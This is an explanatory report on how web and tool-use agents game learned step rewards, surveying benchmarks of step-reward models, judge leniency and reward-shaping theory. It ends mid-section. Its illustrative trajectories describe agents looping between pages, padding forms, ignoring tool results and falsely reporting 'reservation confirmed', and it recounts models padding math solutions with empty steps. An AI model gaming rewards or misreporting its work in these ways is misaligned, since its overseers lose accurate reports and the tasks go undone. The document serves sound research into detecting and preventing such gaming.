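# How web and tool-use agents game learned step rewards

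## What is a step reward, and what counts as gaming it?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing flights or changing the settings of an online shop. A tool-use agent does similar work by calling software directly, such as a search engine, calendar or database. Developers often improve both kinds through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The simplest reward is a single score at the end for whether the agent completed the task. Some developers also score each step, which is called a step reward. Another model usually produces these scores because people cannot grade every click. That model can give high scores to steps that look like progress but do nothing for the task, and an agent in training can learn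 to take more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and this report calls it gaming.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It reads an observation, writes some reasoning, chooses an action, and reads the result. One turn of the loop is a step, and the record of all the steps in one attempt is a trajectory. For web agents, *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes the observation as a screenshot plus the page's accessibility tree, a text listing of its buttons, links and fields. The actions are browser commands such as click, scroll and type. The agent can't see the website's database, so it must infer from the pages what its clicks have changed.

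Suppose an agent is asked to reserve a table for four on Friday at 7 pm. An honest trajectory might take nine steps. The agent searches a booking site, opens a restaurant from the results, sets the party size to four, picks Friday, picks the 7 pm slot, types the user's name, types a phone number, presses the reserve button, and reads the confirmation and reports back. True success means the restaurant's booking system holds the reservation. Anyone with access to that system can check this without using the training scores.

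### Why one score at the end teaches slowly

An outcome reward for this task is 1 if the reservation exists and 0 if it does not. The agent receives it only at the end, which can be many steps away. When Kim and colleagues had people demonstrate web tasks, the median demonstration took about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, with some running past 40. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI), give a range of 50 to 200 steps. A single 0 or 1 gives the training method very little information about which of those steps deserve the credit.

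GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, gives every step in an attempt the same credit, whether or not the step helped. The agent attempts the same task several times, say eight, and GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, applies to every step in the attempt, and training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of the eight attempts end in a reservation and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of -0.25 (GRPO usually rescales these by dividing them by their standard deviation). Training therefore reinforces a pointless scroll in a successful attempt as much as the click on the reserve button, and it discourages a correctly chosen date in a failed attempt along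 with the mistake that came after it. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which one attempt finishes the task in four steps and another in eight. Both earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that half the steps in the longer attempt were unnecessary. Step rewards address these problems by letting a failed attempt that reached the booking form outrank one that never left the home page, and a useful click outrank a wasted one in the same attempt.

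### Where step scores come from

Web-Shepherd, the model that Kim and colleagues built, scores steps against a checklist. It first turns the user's instruction into a short list of subgoals. For each action it then takes in the checklist, the current page and the action, writes a few sentences of feedback, and marks each item Yes, In Progress or No. The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these words rather than the words themselves. For a checklist of $L$ items, an observation $o$ and an action $a$, it is

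$$r(o,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

and Kim and colleagues average the result over several samples of the feedback.

For the restaurant, the checklist might have four items: find a restaurant with a free table; set the party size, date and time; enter contact details; submit the booking. After the agent clicks the 7 pm slot, the model might give the first item a 0.9 probability of Yes. It might give the second 0.8 for Yes and 0.2 for In Progress, which earns half credit, so that item scores 0.9. The third gets 0.2 for In Progress, worth 0.1, and the fourth gets 0. The total is 1.9, which divided by four items gives a step score of about 0.48. The In Progress label improved rankings when Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to score actions with a checklist. GPT-4o-mini ranked the right action first among five candidates in 40.7 percent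 of cases with the label and 33.5 percent without it.

Kim and colleagues used these scores at run time to pick the best of five candidate actions before the agent took one. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success on 165 web tasks rose from 23.6 to 34.5 percent. *WebOperator* (2025) borrows the checklist method for the same purpose. Kim and colleagues left training an agent on the scores with reinforcement learning to future work, and they warned that agents might exploit a weak reward model through shortcuts that leave the task undone. Web-Shepherd clearly illustrates how a step score works, but it offers no evidence on whether training would make the score less reliable.

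A second approach estimates later success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score of a reasoning step as the probability that the steps so far lead to a correct final answer:

$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

where $q$ is the question and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the steps taken. That definition comes from mathematics and similar problems, but it carries over to agents easily enough, and AgentPRM, a step reward model for agents, relies on an estimate of this kind. If six in ten attempts that reach the 7 pm slot end in a reservation, reaching the slot is worth 0.6.

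In the third option, a developer prompts a general model to act as judge, with no special training. ClawGUI, an open-source system for training agents that operate phone apps, does this with a Qwen model. After each action, the judge receives screenshots from before and after it, along with the list of actions so far, and rates whether the latest action contributed to the task. Other judges receive more information. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, a method for search agents in which the judge looks back at each turn using the whole trajectory and the correct answer.

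Much like the agent, a judge that works from screenshots receives only pages and text, so it cannot check the booking system itself to confirm that it holds a reservation.

### How the score enters training

ClawGUI's rule is the simplest possible one. It adds the two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{step}}$$

In their main comparison, Tang and colleagues got 14.5 percent success with an outcome reward alone and 17.1 percent with step rewards added, a difference of three tasks on a benchmark of 117 phone tasks. They also switched the algorithm from GRPO to GiGPO, which additionally compares steps taken from the same screen in different attempts, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the gain came from the step rewards.

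Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, offer cleaner evidence that step rewards can help. They keep GRPO's outcome advantage and add, at half weight, a step advantage that compares each step's score with the average over all steps in the sampled attempts. On desktop tasks, where a script checks the final state of the machine, the mean success rate over three runs was 34.5 percent, against 30.4 percent for GRPO with outcome rewards only. On the Chrome tasks, which are the closest to web work, it was 43.4 percent, against 37.0 percent. The worry about gaming has to be weighed against gains like these.

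The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step reward model rewards plausible-looking steps rather than valid ones, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sparse rewards slow learning and overly dense ones encourage reward hacking.

### Four ways to look busy without booking a table

Each of the following trajectories could collect good step scores on the restaurant task, and each ends with no reservation in the booking system.

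- The agent searches, opens a restaurant, goes back to the results page, opens another, goes back again, and carries on like this until it runs out of steps. Every visit resembles a sensible comparison of options.
- The agent opens the booking form and fills in fields that do not matter, such as the occasion, a seating preference and a note about allergies. The form looks fuller in each screenshot, but the time stays blank.
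- The agent calls a tool that checks availability. The tool returns that 7 pm is full and 8:30 pm is free. The agent ignores the answer and keeps requesting 7 pm. A judge that scores the call alone will find nothing wrong with it, since checking availability is what a careful agent would do.
- The agent completes the form, never presses the reserve button, and writes "reservation confirmed". A judge that gives weight to the agent's own account may mark the last subgoal as done. Shang and colleagues guard against this in their prompts, which instruct the model that the agent's text does not prove that an action took place.

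### What counts as gaming

None of these trajectories is proof of gaming by itself. Gaming is behaviour that training reinforces because it raises the step reward, even though it does not advance the task. Whether behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends on its cause as well as how it looks, and a lot of bad behaviour has other causes.

Honest mistakes are the most common kind of failure. An agent that books Saturday instead of Friday has failed, but not because step scores trained it to prefer Saturday. Repeating an action can also be an honest mistake. Kim and colleagues note that current web agents often enter the same query repeatedly after a minor problem, which can be explained without step rewards.

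Some detours are harmless. A person looking for a restaurant might also open one, find it full and return to the results page. Shang and colleagues try to account for this in the score. Their judge labels each action by its contribution, and if the action worked as intended, a fixed table converts the label into a number: 1.0 for a milestone, 0.8 for a useful and efficient step, 0.6 for a useful but inefficient one, 0.4 for exploration, 0.2 for a redundant step and 0 for a harmful one. They then multiply this number by a similar score for the subgoal that the action belongs to. The first return to the results page is exploration, but the tenth is probably redundant. Both are the same click, so scoring it correctly depends on whether the judge can distinguish the two situations.

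Step scores can also be wrong without any gaming. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, and sometimes put items on the checklist that the website made impossible, such as using a filter that did not exist. The opposite error is a false positive, a high score for a useless step, which the agent can exploit. It becomes gaming when the agent starts to produce more of the steps that trigger it during training.

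*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) tries to make this distinction formal. It separates the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy, which training uses in its place. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is almost impossible to meet. Over all possible policies (rules the agent could follow for choosing actions), a proxy that is more than a rescaled copy of the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any step reward is therefore hackable in this sense, though the result doesn't show whether an agent will find the hack in a given training run.

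Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that can classify actual cases as reward hacking or not. They require that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the agent before reinforcement learning. This excludes scores that never tracked the goal. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. They argue that any definition needs a threshold like this, because a mediocre result is not necessarily due to hacking.

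For step rewards, a somewhat looser test is more practical. It counts as gaming any case where the step reward rises during training while true success stays flat or falls. Suppose an agent books a table in 30 of 100 attempts both before and after training, while its average step score doubles. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as hacking, since the agent is no worse than it was. The looser test does count it, because the score rose without any increase in bookings. This test also suits agents that start with low success rates and have little room to get worse.

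The test works only if someone measures true success independently of the reward, because a judge that wrongly accepts "reservation confirmed" will raise both curves. Success can also stay flat without gaming, if the agent gets better at the first seven steps of the booking but still fails at the eighth. Reading the trajectories, or comparing the run with one trained on outcome rewards alone, helps to distinguish this from gaming. The test also misses gaming that grows alongside real learning, because both curves rise even though gaming causes part of the rise in step reward.

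Tampering is a separate behaviour that this report does not cover. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" broadly, for six categories of behaviour seen in training or outside it. One of them, reward tampering, covers models that rewrite the code that computes their reward, and another covers interference with the surrounding machinery, such as a test runner or a time limit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also distinguishes overwriting test files from producing output that exploits what a checker accepts. A restaurant agent that edited the script that looks up the reservation would be tampering. The agent that returns to the results page for whatever reward the scoring model gives another visit is not, because it leaves that model unchanged.

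## Which unhelpful steps do reward models already mistake for progress?

A step reward model makes mistakes before any agent trains against it, and an agent can learn to exploit them during training. Researchers look for these mistakes by running reward models and judges on fixed sets of steps or trajectories that people or scripts have already labelled. The models make two main errors. They credit actions that worked as intended but did not advance the task, and they are much more likely to approve failed work than to reject good work. Most of the evidence on the first error concerns single steps, while the evidence on the second mostly concerns whole trajectories and so applies less directly to step rewards.

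### Superficial form filling

The restaurant agent fills in optional fields and leaves the time blank. Each action works, in that the text goes into the right field and the page shows no error. A reward model that checks whether an action succeeded, or whether it resembles what people usually do at that stage of a booking, will score these actions highly.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArbiter* that checklist scoring, the method behind Web-Shepherd, applies a fixed template and often credits actions that are only superficially correct. Their two examples are single steps on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code.

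In one task, the agent had to create a milestone, which is a dated target for a project. GitLab keeps milestones under "Issues", and the page's menu showed that link. But Web-Shepherd's checklist had an item for finding the milestone option under "Project information", so clicking "Project information" earned an In Progress on that item, while correctly clicking "Issues" earned a No.

The other example is closer to what an agent could exploit. The agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposed change to the code) and reply to its author, but the page listed several and didn't show which one the user meant. Web-Shepherd marked the item "Review Merge Request Content" as Yes for opening an arbitrary request, and No for using the search bar to find the right one. An agent trained on that score could learn to open merge requests at random. Zhang and colleagues picked both examples to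 show a rival model's strengths, so they establish that the error occurs but not how often.

Their alternative, WebArbiter, is given two candidate actions and writes a summary of the page, lists weighted criteria, compares the actions against them, and then names the better one. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 pairs of actions. They used 10,000 of these to teach it to imitate justifications written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On the rest they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and -1 otherwise.

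They also built a test, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four collections of web tasks. Each step comes with one correct action and four wrong ones, and a model passes only if it prefers the correct action to all four. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter (7B) | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
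| WebArbiter's base model, trained to reason without stated criteria | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |

WebArbiter beats GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web, which also supplied WebArbiter's training data. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) points out this overlap and tests only on the other three collections. WebArbiter's lead across those three is about 3 points, and GPT-5 does better on WebArena. AssistantBench has only 30 steps, so the 6.7-point gap there is a difference of two steps.

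Web-Shepherd learned from the same Mind2Web data but does badly outside it. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, it picked the better of two actions 54.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who trained an agent on those scores would be rewarding near-random choices, plus whatever the checklist happens to favour.

The second row of the table suggests that written reasoning alone doesn't fix this. Without explicit criteria, the model did even better on Mind2Web but lost 25 to 30 points everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that such a model tends to justify an action after the fact, based on how plausible it looks.

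WebArbiter also makes mistakes. In one task, the agent had to open its to-do list, and WebArbiter had to choose between clicking the link and hovering over it. It chose hovering because its most heavily weighted criterion was correctness and safety, and hovering does not commit the agent to anything. Hovering does nothing on that page, but the accessibility tree does not record this. In another case, WebArbiter preferred a click on the wrong element because the agent's stated reason for the click fitted the task.

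### Scoring execution and contribution separately

Shang and colleagues address superficial form filling directly by having their judge give each action two labels. One rates the action's contribution, from milestone to harmful, and the other records whether the action worked (completed, partial, failed or uncertain). A failed action scores 0 whatever its purpose, and a redundant action scores at most 0.2 even if completed. As a further safeguard, they multiply this score by the subgoal's score.

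Suppose the agent fills in the occasion field while completing the booking form. The action works but is redundant, so it scores 0.2. The subgoal, completing the form, is useful and efficient, so it scores 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.16. Averaging them would give 0.5, with most of the useless action's credit coming from the subgoal. Shang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 to separate approvals from rejections in their tests, so this action is rejected under the product but would be approved under the average. When they replaced the product with an equally weighted sum, the share of bad actions that the judge rejected fell from 73.9 to 53.5 percent.

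CUARewardBench, a 2026 test of step scores, uses desktop trajectories from seven agents in which people labelled key good and bad actions. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, Shang and colleagues' method agreed with the human labels on 81.3 percent of actions. With two standard prompts, the same model agreed on 67.3 and 70.8 percent, and GPT-5 agreed on 77.7 percent with the better of the two. The method improved on the first prompt by catching more bad actions. With that prompt, Qwen3.6-27B approved 95.1 percent of the good actions but rejected only 36.6 percent of the bad ones. With the new method, it approved 87.8 percent of the good actions and rejected twice as many bad ones.

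The judge also needs to see what happened after a step, because later steps often show whether it helped. Shang and colleagues therefore group the steps that serve one subgoal and score them together. When they instead cut the trajectory into fixed windows of five screenshots, the judge rejected only 47.2 percent of bad actions. They did not test a version with a single label per action, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating execution from contribution rather than from the grouping and the rest of the method.

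Results were much worse on a second 2026 test, CUAStepBench, which labels every step of a trajectory, not just the key ones. This is closer to what training on step rewards requires. Shang and colleagues' method found 57.2 percent of the error steps, and only 30.6 percent of the steps it flagged were real errors. The other judges they compared mostly raised fewer false alarms, but none found more than a third of the error steps. Obviously bad actions are apparently much easier to catch than ordinary wasted ones. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) offers a similar step-level test for agents that call tools.

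### How readily judges approve failed work

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found that models judging whole trajectories leaned towards approval, across more than 13 model families and 28 prompt designs. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. They collected about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The judge received the full sequence of screenshots and actions and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure, with partial success counted as failure. Scripts with access to the final state of the website or machine supplied the correct answer.

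The judges recognized most successes but also approved many failures. GPT-4.1 Mini approved 96 percent of successful trajectories and rejected only 40 percent of failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Lite rejected 34 percent of failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55 percent and GPT-5 78 percent. (Andrade and colleagues describe the low end of the rejection rates as 50 percent, although four models in their results fall below that.) Newer and stronger judges do better, but GPT-5 still approved more than one in five failed trajectories.

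These rates do more damage when the agent fails often. On the web tasks, where the agent succeeded 47 percent of the time, a judge that reasons before answering approved 90 percent of successes and 53 percent of failures, so about 40 percent of its approvals went to failed trajectories. On the desktop tasks, the judge approved only 37 percent of failures, but the agent succeeded just 22 percent of the time, so about 57 percent of the approvals were wrong. An agent usually fails at most tasks at the start of training, so a lenient judge's approvals are least reliable then.

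Giving the judge more computation barely helped. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the share of web failures it rejected from 44 to 47 percent, and a majority vote over several answers brought it to 48. A built-in thinking mode reached 55 percent, and adding voting didn't improve that. Detailed criteria that other researchers had written for the benchmark raised the share to 53 percent but also made the judge reject more successes. Part of the reason is that the judges' reasoning justified the flawed trajectory. In one example, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product and added the first result to the cart, and the judge approved this even though the agent had never sorted by price or checked out.

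Majority voting also fails for a statistical reason. On failed web trajectories, a single answer from the judge was correct only 48 percent of the time, and voting doesn't improve accuracy when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

A stricter rule would approve a trajectory only if every vote approves it. With four independent votes at the rates Andrade and colleagues measured, the share of failures approved would drop from 52 to about 7 percent, and the share of successes approved would drop from 91 to about 69 percent. But the votes are not independent. If they were, a majority vote would approve nearly every success, but it raised the approval rate only from 90 to 92 percent. The judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same trajectories, so requiring unanimity would remove fewer false approvals than the calculation suggests. It would also still reject some real successes,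 which are scarce when the agent is weak.

### Describing success before looking

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two prompts. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions, and describes what good behaviour would look like. In the second, it receives the trajectory along with its own description and gives a verdict. In the shopping example, the description would probably include sorting by price and completing the purchase, so the judge can detect that the agent did neither.

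The method improved failure detection for every model tested as a judge. GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most in both failure detection, which rose from 40 to 65 percent, and overall accuracy, which rose by 14 percentage points. GPT-5 had less room to improve and rejected 87 percent of failures, up from 78. However, most judges also approved fewer successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, approved 88 percent of them, down from 94. Some of these new rejections are arguably correct, because the scripts count a run as successful if the agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest.

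The stricter judge also gave the agent more useful feedback during web tasks. The feedback raised success from 45 to 54 percent when the judge used the two-step method, but only to 46 percent when it didn't. This feedback guided the agent at run time and was not a training reward.

Andrade and colleagues' method works, while Web-Shepherd has a lot of trouble even though it also writes its checklist before it looks at any action. A likely reason is that a checklist names the steps to take, when a website may offer another route, whereas a general description of success leaves the route open. Andrade and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied to partial trajectories or subtasks, which would bring it closer to step rewards, but they leave this for later work.

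### What experts found in approved trajectories

Andrade and colleagues relied on imperfect scripts, several of which they had to repair first. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) instead had six experts review 1,302 web trajectories from four agents. For each trajectory, the experts recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects, or repeated its actions. Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges of whole trajectories with these labels.

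The main measure was precision, the share of approved trajectories that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, GPT-4o given the final page's accessibility tree, reached 69.8 percent, so about three in ten of the trajectories it approved had failed. The weakest judge reached 52.5 percent. Precision also depended heavily on the tasks, as the best judge scored 94.6 percent on the simpler office tasks and 63.0 percent on VisualWebArena.

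One false positive resembles the missing click on the reserve button. A user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, added it to the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Other judges accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a filter.

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges directly about repetition, the closest this test comes to scoring steps. A GPT-4o-mini judge given both the accessibility tree and a screenshot flagged only 16.8 percent of the trajectories in which experts saw a loop without progress. Given only the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, it flagged 59.1 percent, so the extra information seems to have made it worse at detecting loops. When it did report a loop, it was usually right, so a developer could use its reports to penalize repetition, but an agent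 could still repeat itself often without triggering the penalty.

The scripts that came with these benchmarks reached a precision of 83.8 percent, higher than any judge's, but detected only 55.9 percent of the successes. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Measuring a rise in true success with only a script can therefore miss part of what the agent learned. Hu and colleagues likewise do not assume that rewards a program can check are complete or impossible to game.

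### Why benchmark accuracy does not predict behaviour under training

All of these tests use steps from an agent that never received the reward model's scores, so it had no reason to favour steps that the model overrates. An agent trained on those scores does have a reason, and one error that it can find and repeat may matter more than a hundred scattered ones. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except filling in optional form fields, which it always wrongly counts as progress. If 10 of the 1,000 steps in a benchmark fill in such fields, the model is 99 percent accurate. If an agent then trains on its scores until 300 of every 1,000 steps fill in optional fields, the same model is right about only 70 percent of the agent's steps.

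How a benchmark is built can also hide errors. For the wrong answers in WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues kept only actions that were clearly invalid or made no progress, removing any that might have worked. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out the borderline detours that are hardest to score. Every question also contains a correct action, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when all of an agent's attempts at a step are useless. This can happen in training, and a model that picks the better of two actions will still choose one.

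A reward model's benchmark rank does not reliably predict how useful its scores are, even when they are not used for training. On the WebArena steps in WebPRMBench, GPT-4o-mini passed 56.7 percent and Web-Shepherd 43.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues then used reward models to choose among a GPT-4o-mini agent's candidate actions at run time. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks, GPT-4o-mini raised success by 1 percentage point, Web-Shepherd by 11 and WebArbiter by 17, so Web-Shepherd helped more than GPT-4o-mini despite its lower benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues took the Web-Shepherd figure from the original Web-Shepherd paper without rerunning it, so a difference in set-up may explain some of the gap.

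Even choosing the best of several candidates puts some pressure on a reward model, and the pressure grows with the number of candidates. *PRO-Step* (2026) measured the effect on question answering with retrieved documents, using reward models that scored each reasoning step. It generated 128 reasoning trajectories per question and had a reward model pick the best from a pool that grew from 1 to 128. With two reward models built for other problems, one for mathematics and one for general reasoning, the chosen answers got worse as the pool grew and were often worse than a simple majority vote. A larger pool contains more good answers, but also more bad answers that happen to score well. These models were working outside their own field, as Web-Shepherd does on an unfamiliar site, but the result may not hold for web agents.

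Missed errors may still make training less effective, though the evidence here is a single comparison. Shang and colleagues also trained their desktop agent with step rewards from SeekJudge, one of the judges that found fewer error steps on CUAStepBench. The agent's success rate averaged 31.4 percent, only a point above training with outcome rewards alone and about 3 points below training with their own method.

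Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias gets worse as the agent becomes stronger relative to the judge. They compared different agents rather than following one through training. If the pattern also holds during training, a fixed judge will become more lenient as the agent improves, even if the agent never learns to target the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues leave training an agent on WebArbiter's scores to future work, as the Web-Shepherd paper does for its own model. The benchmark results for both models therefore don't show what an agent would learn from their scores.

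## How does adding up step scores pay for repeated steps?

An agent can learn to take useless steps even when the step reward model ranks them below useful ones. If training adds up the scores and every score is positive, the agent can always raise its total by taking another step. Other ways of combining the scores remove this loophole but tend to create a smaller one. Most of the theory dates from the 1990s and concerns simple simulated agents. The experiments with language models mostly come from mathematics and question answering, where adding a step only means writing another line.

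### When a long failure outscores a short success

Suppose the restaurant agent books the table in five steps. The reward model gives each step 0.8, and the agent gets 1 for success, so the total is 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5.0. In another attempt, the agent goes back and forth between the results page and restaurant pages for twelve steps and never books. The reward model correctly rates these steps lower, at 0.6 each, but they add up to 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. Training reinforces the failed attempt because its total is higher.

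The circling attempt overtakes the booking at its ninth step. If the reward model scored circling at only 0.2, this would take 26 steps. A larger reward for success would also only delay it. A limit of eight steps would prevent it here, but many web tasks need 20 steps or more, so a developer can't set the limit that low.

### What the mean, the minimum and the change in score reward instead

Training could use the mean of the step scores, or only the lowest one. It could also pay each step the change in score since the previous step, counting from zero. In that case everything cancels except the last score:

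$$(r_1-0)+(r_2-r_1)+\dots+(r_n-r_{n-1})=r_n$$

All three rules give the booking 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and the circling attempt 0.6, so the booking scores higher. The rules differ when a necessary step gets a low score. Suppose the site requires a login, and the reward model gives the login page 0.2 because it leads away from the booking form. An attempt that logs in gets step scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. The agent could also stop after two steps and fail. Let $p$ be the chance that continuing ends in a reservation, and assume the step scores are the same either way.

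| Rule | Five-step booking | Twelve steps of circling | Continue through login | Stop before login | Continuing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 + p | 1.6 | always |
| Mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 + p | 0.8 | p > 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 + p | 0.8 | p > 0.6 |
| Change in score | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + p | 0.8 | p > 0 |

When an attempt is scored by its minimum step score, an agent that would succeed less than 60 percent of the time does better by quitting before the login. Most agents are that weak early in training. Using the mean causes the same problem less severely, but it also rewards padding with easy steps. Four extra steps at 0.9 would raise the mean of the login attempt from 0.7 to 0.78. Padding doesn't change the minimum if the added steps score above the worst step.

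The change rule works well for the login, because the agent loses 0.6 on the login page and gets it back on the next step. But the total depends on the last score, so the agent benefits from ending wherever the reward model gives the highest score.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an early version of the circling problem in 1998, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If the agent earns one point for each metre towards the goal and loses none for each metre away, it earns ten points per lap of a circle ten metres across.

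Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such "bugs" to the form of the added reward. Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can stand for how close the agent is to finishing. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, a loop from page A to B to C and back to A earns

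$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)]+[\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)]+[\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)]=0$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Each lap would then earn ten points riding toward the goal and lose ten riding away. With $\gamma$ below 1 and a positive potential, a loop of $n$ steps from $A$ back to $A$ has a small net loss of $(1-\gamma^n)\Phi(A)$.

The same cancellation applies to a whole attempt through states $s_0$ to $s_n$:

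$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. If the potential is also zero at the end of every attempt, shaping changes all the totals by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless more is known about the environment.

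### Where the cancellation breaks down

The potential must be a fixed function of the state, so that a page has the same value when the agent arrives as when it leaves. A judge that rates actions does not guarantee this. It might give 0.2 for opening a restaurant's page, which looks like progress, and 0 for going back to the results. Each round trip then earns 0.2, as with the bicycle. If the judge scored pages instead, and each step's reward were the new page's score minus the previous page's, a round trip would gain no reward.

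The potential must also be the same at every ending, and the plain change rule violates this condition because it lets the agent keep the last score. Suppose the agent has filled in the booking form, and pressing the reserve button works 10 percent of the time. Success leads to a confirmation page that scores 1.0 and earns another 1 for the outcome, while failure leads to an error page that scores 0.3. Pressing the button therefore earns 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47 on average. If the agent instead writes "reservation confirmed" without pressing anything, and the judge believes it and scores the final state 0.9, the agent earns almost twice as much.

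Setting the potential to zero at every ending fixes this. The agent gains 0.9 on the way to the false claim and loses 0.9 when it stops, for a total of 0. Pressing the button now earns 0.1 on average, which is its chance of success. Running out of steps must also count as an ending, or the agent could keep an inflated score by continuing until it reaches the limit.

This protection limits how much step scores can help training. Every attempt's total now equals its outcome reward, apart from a constant. If a method such as GRPO gives all the steps in an attempt the same credit based on that total, the step scores have no effect. They help only if training credits each step with the rewards that follow it. A step's credit is then the outcome minus the potential just before the step, so a step gets more credit when the attempt succeeds from an unpromising position than from a promising one.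 The theorem also takes the outcome reward as given, so if a judge decides the outcome and accepts "reservation confirmed" as a success, shaping preserves that mistake.

### Empty steps in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of adding up step scores during training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct answer, then added a step reward model's score at every step. Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent. With step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data.

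The model had learned to write many short steps, some just one word or an emoji. One solution earned a total of 146. No step could score more than 1 and a correct answer counted for 5, so the solution must have had over 140 steps. The reward model gave the emptiest steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but even those scores increased the total. A more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem unless it gave padding zero or less.

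Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by hand to compare scoring rules. With a fixed penalty per step, adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step still raised the score by a large amount. Dividing the scores by the number of steps prevented those gains, but repeating the last sentence enough times still raised the score above that of the original solution. Normalizing the scores by their standard deviation only delayed the damage in training, where accuracy fell from 29.7 percent after two passes to 12.4 percent after five.

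They proposed two rules of their own. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r^{\text{Clip}}_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the honest booking gets 0 for its steps and 1 for success, while the circling attempt loses 0.1 per step, or 1.2 in total. With a threshold of 0.5, circling has no penalty. Clip can never add reward for an extra step, but it penalizes necessary steps that score low, and an agent can avoid those penalties by stopping early.

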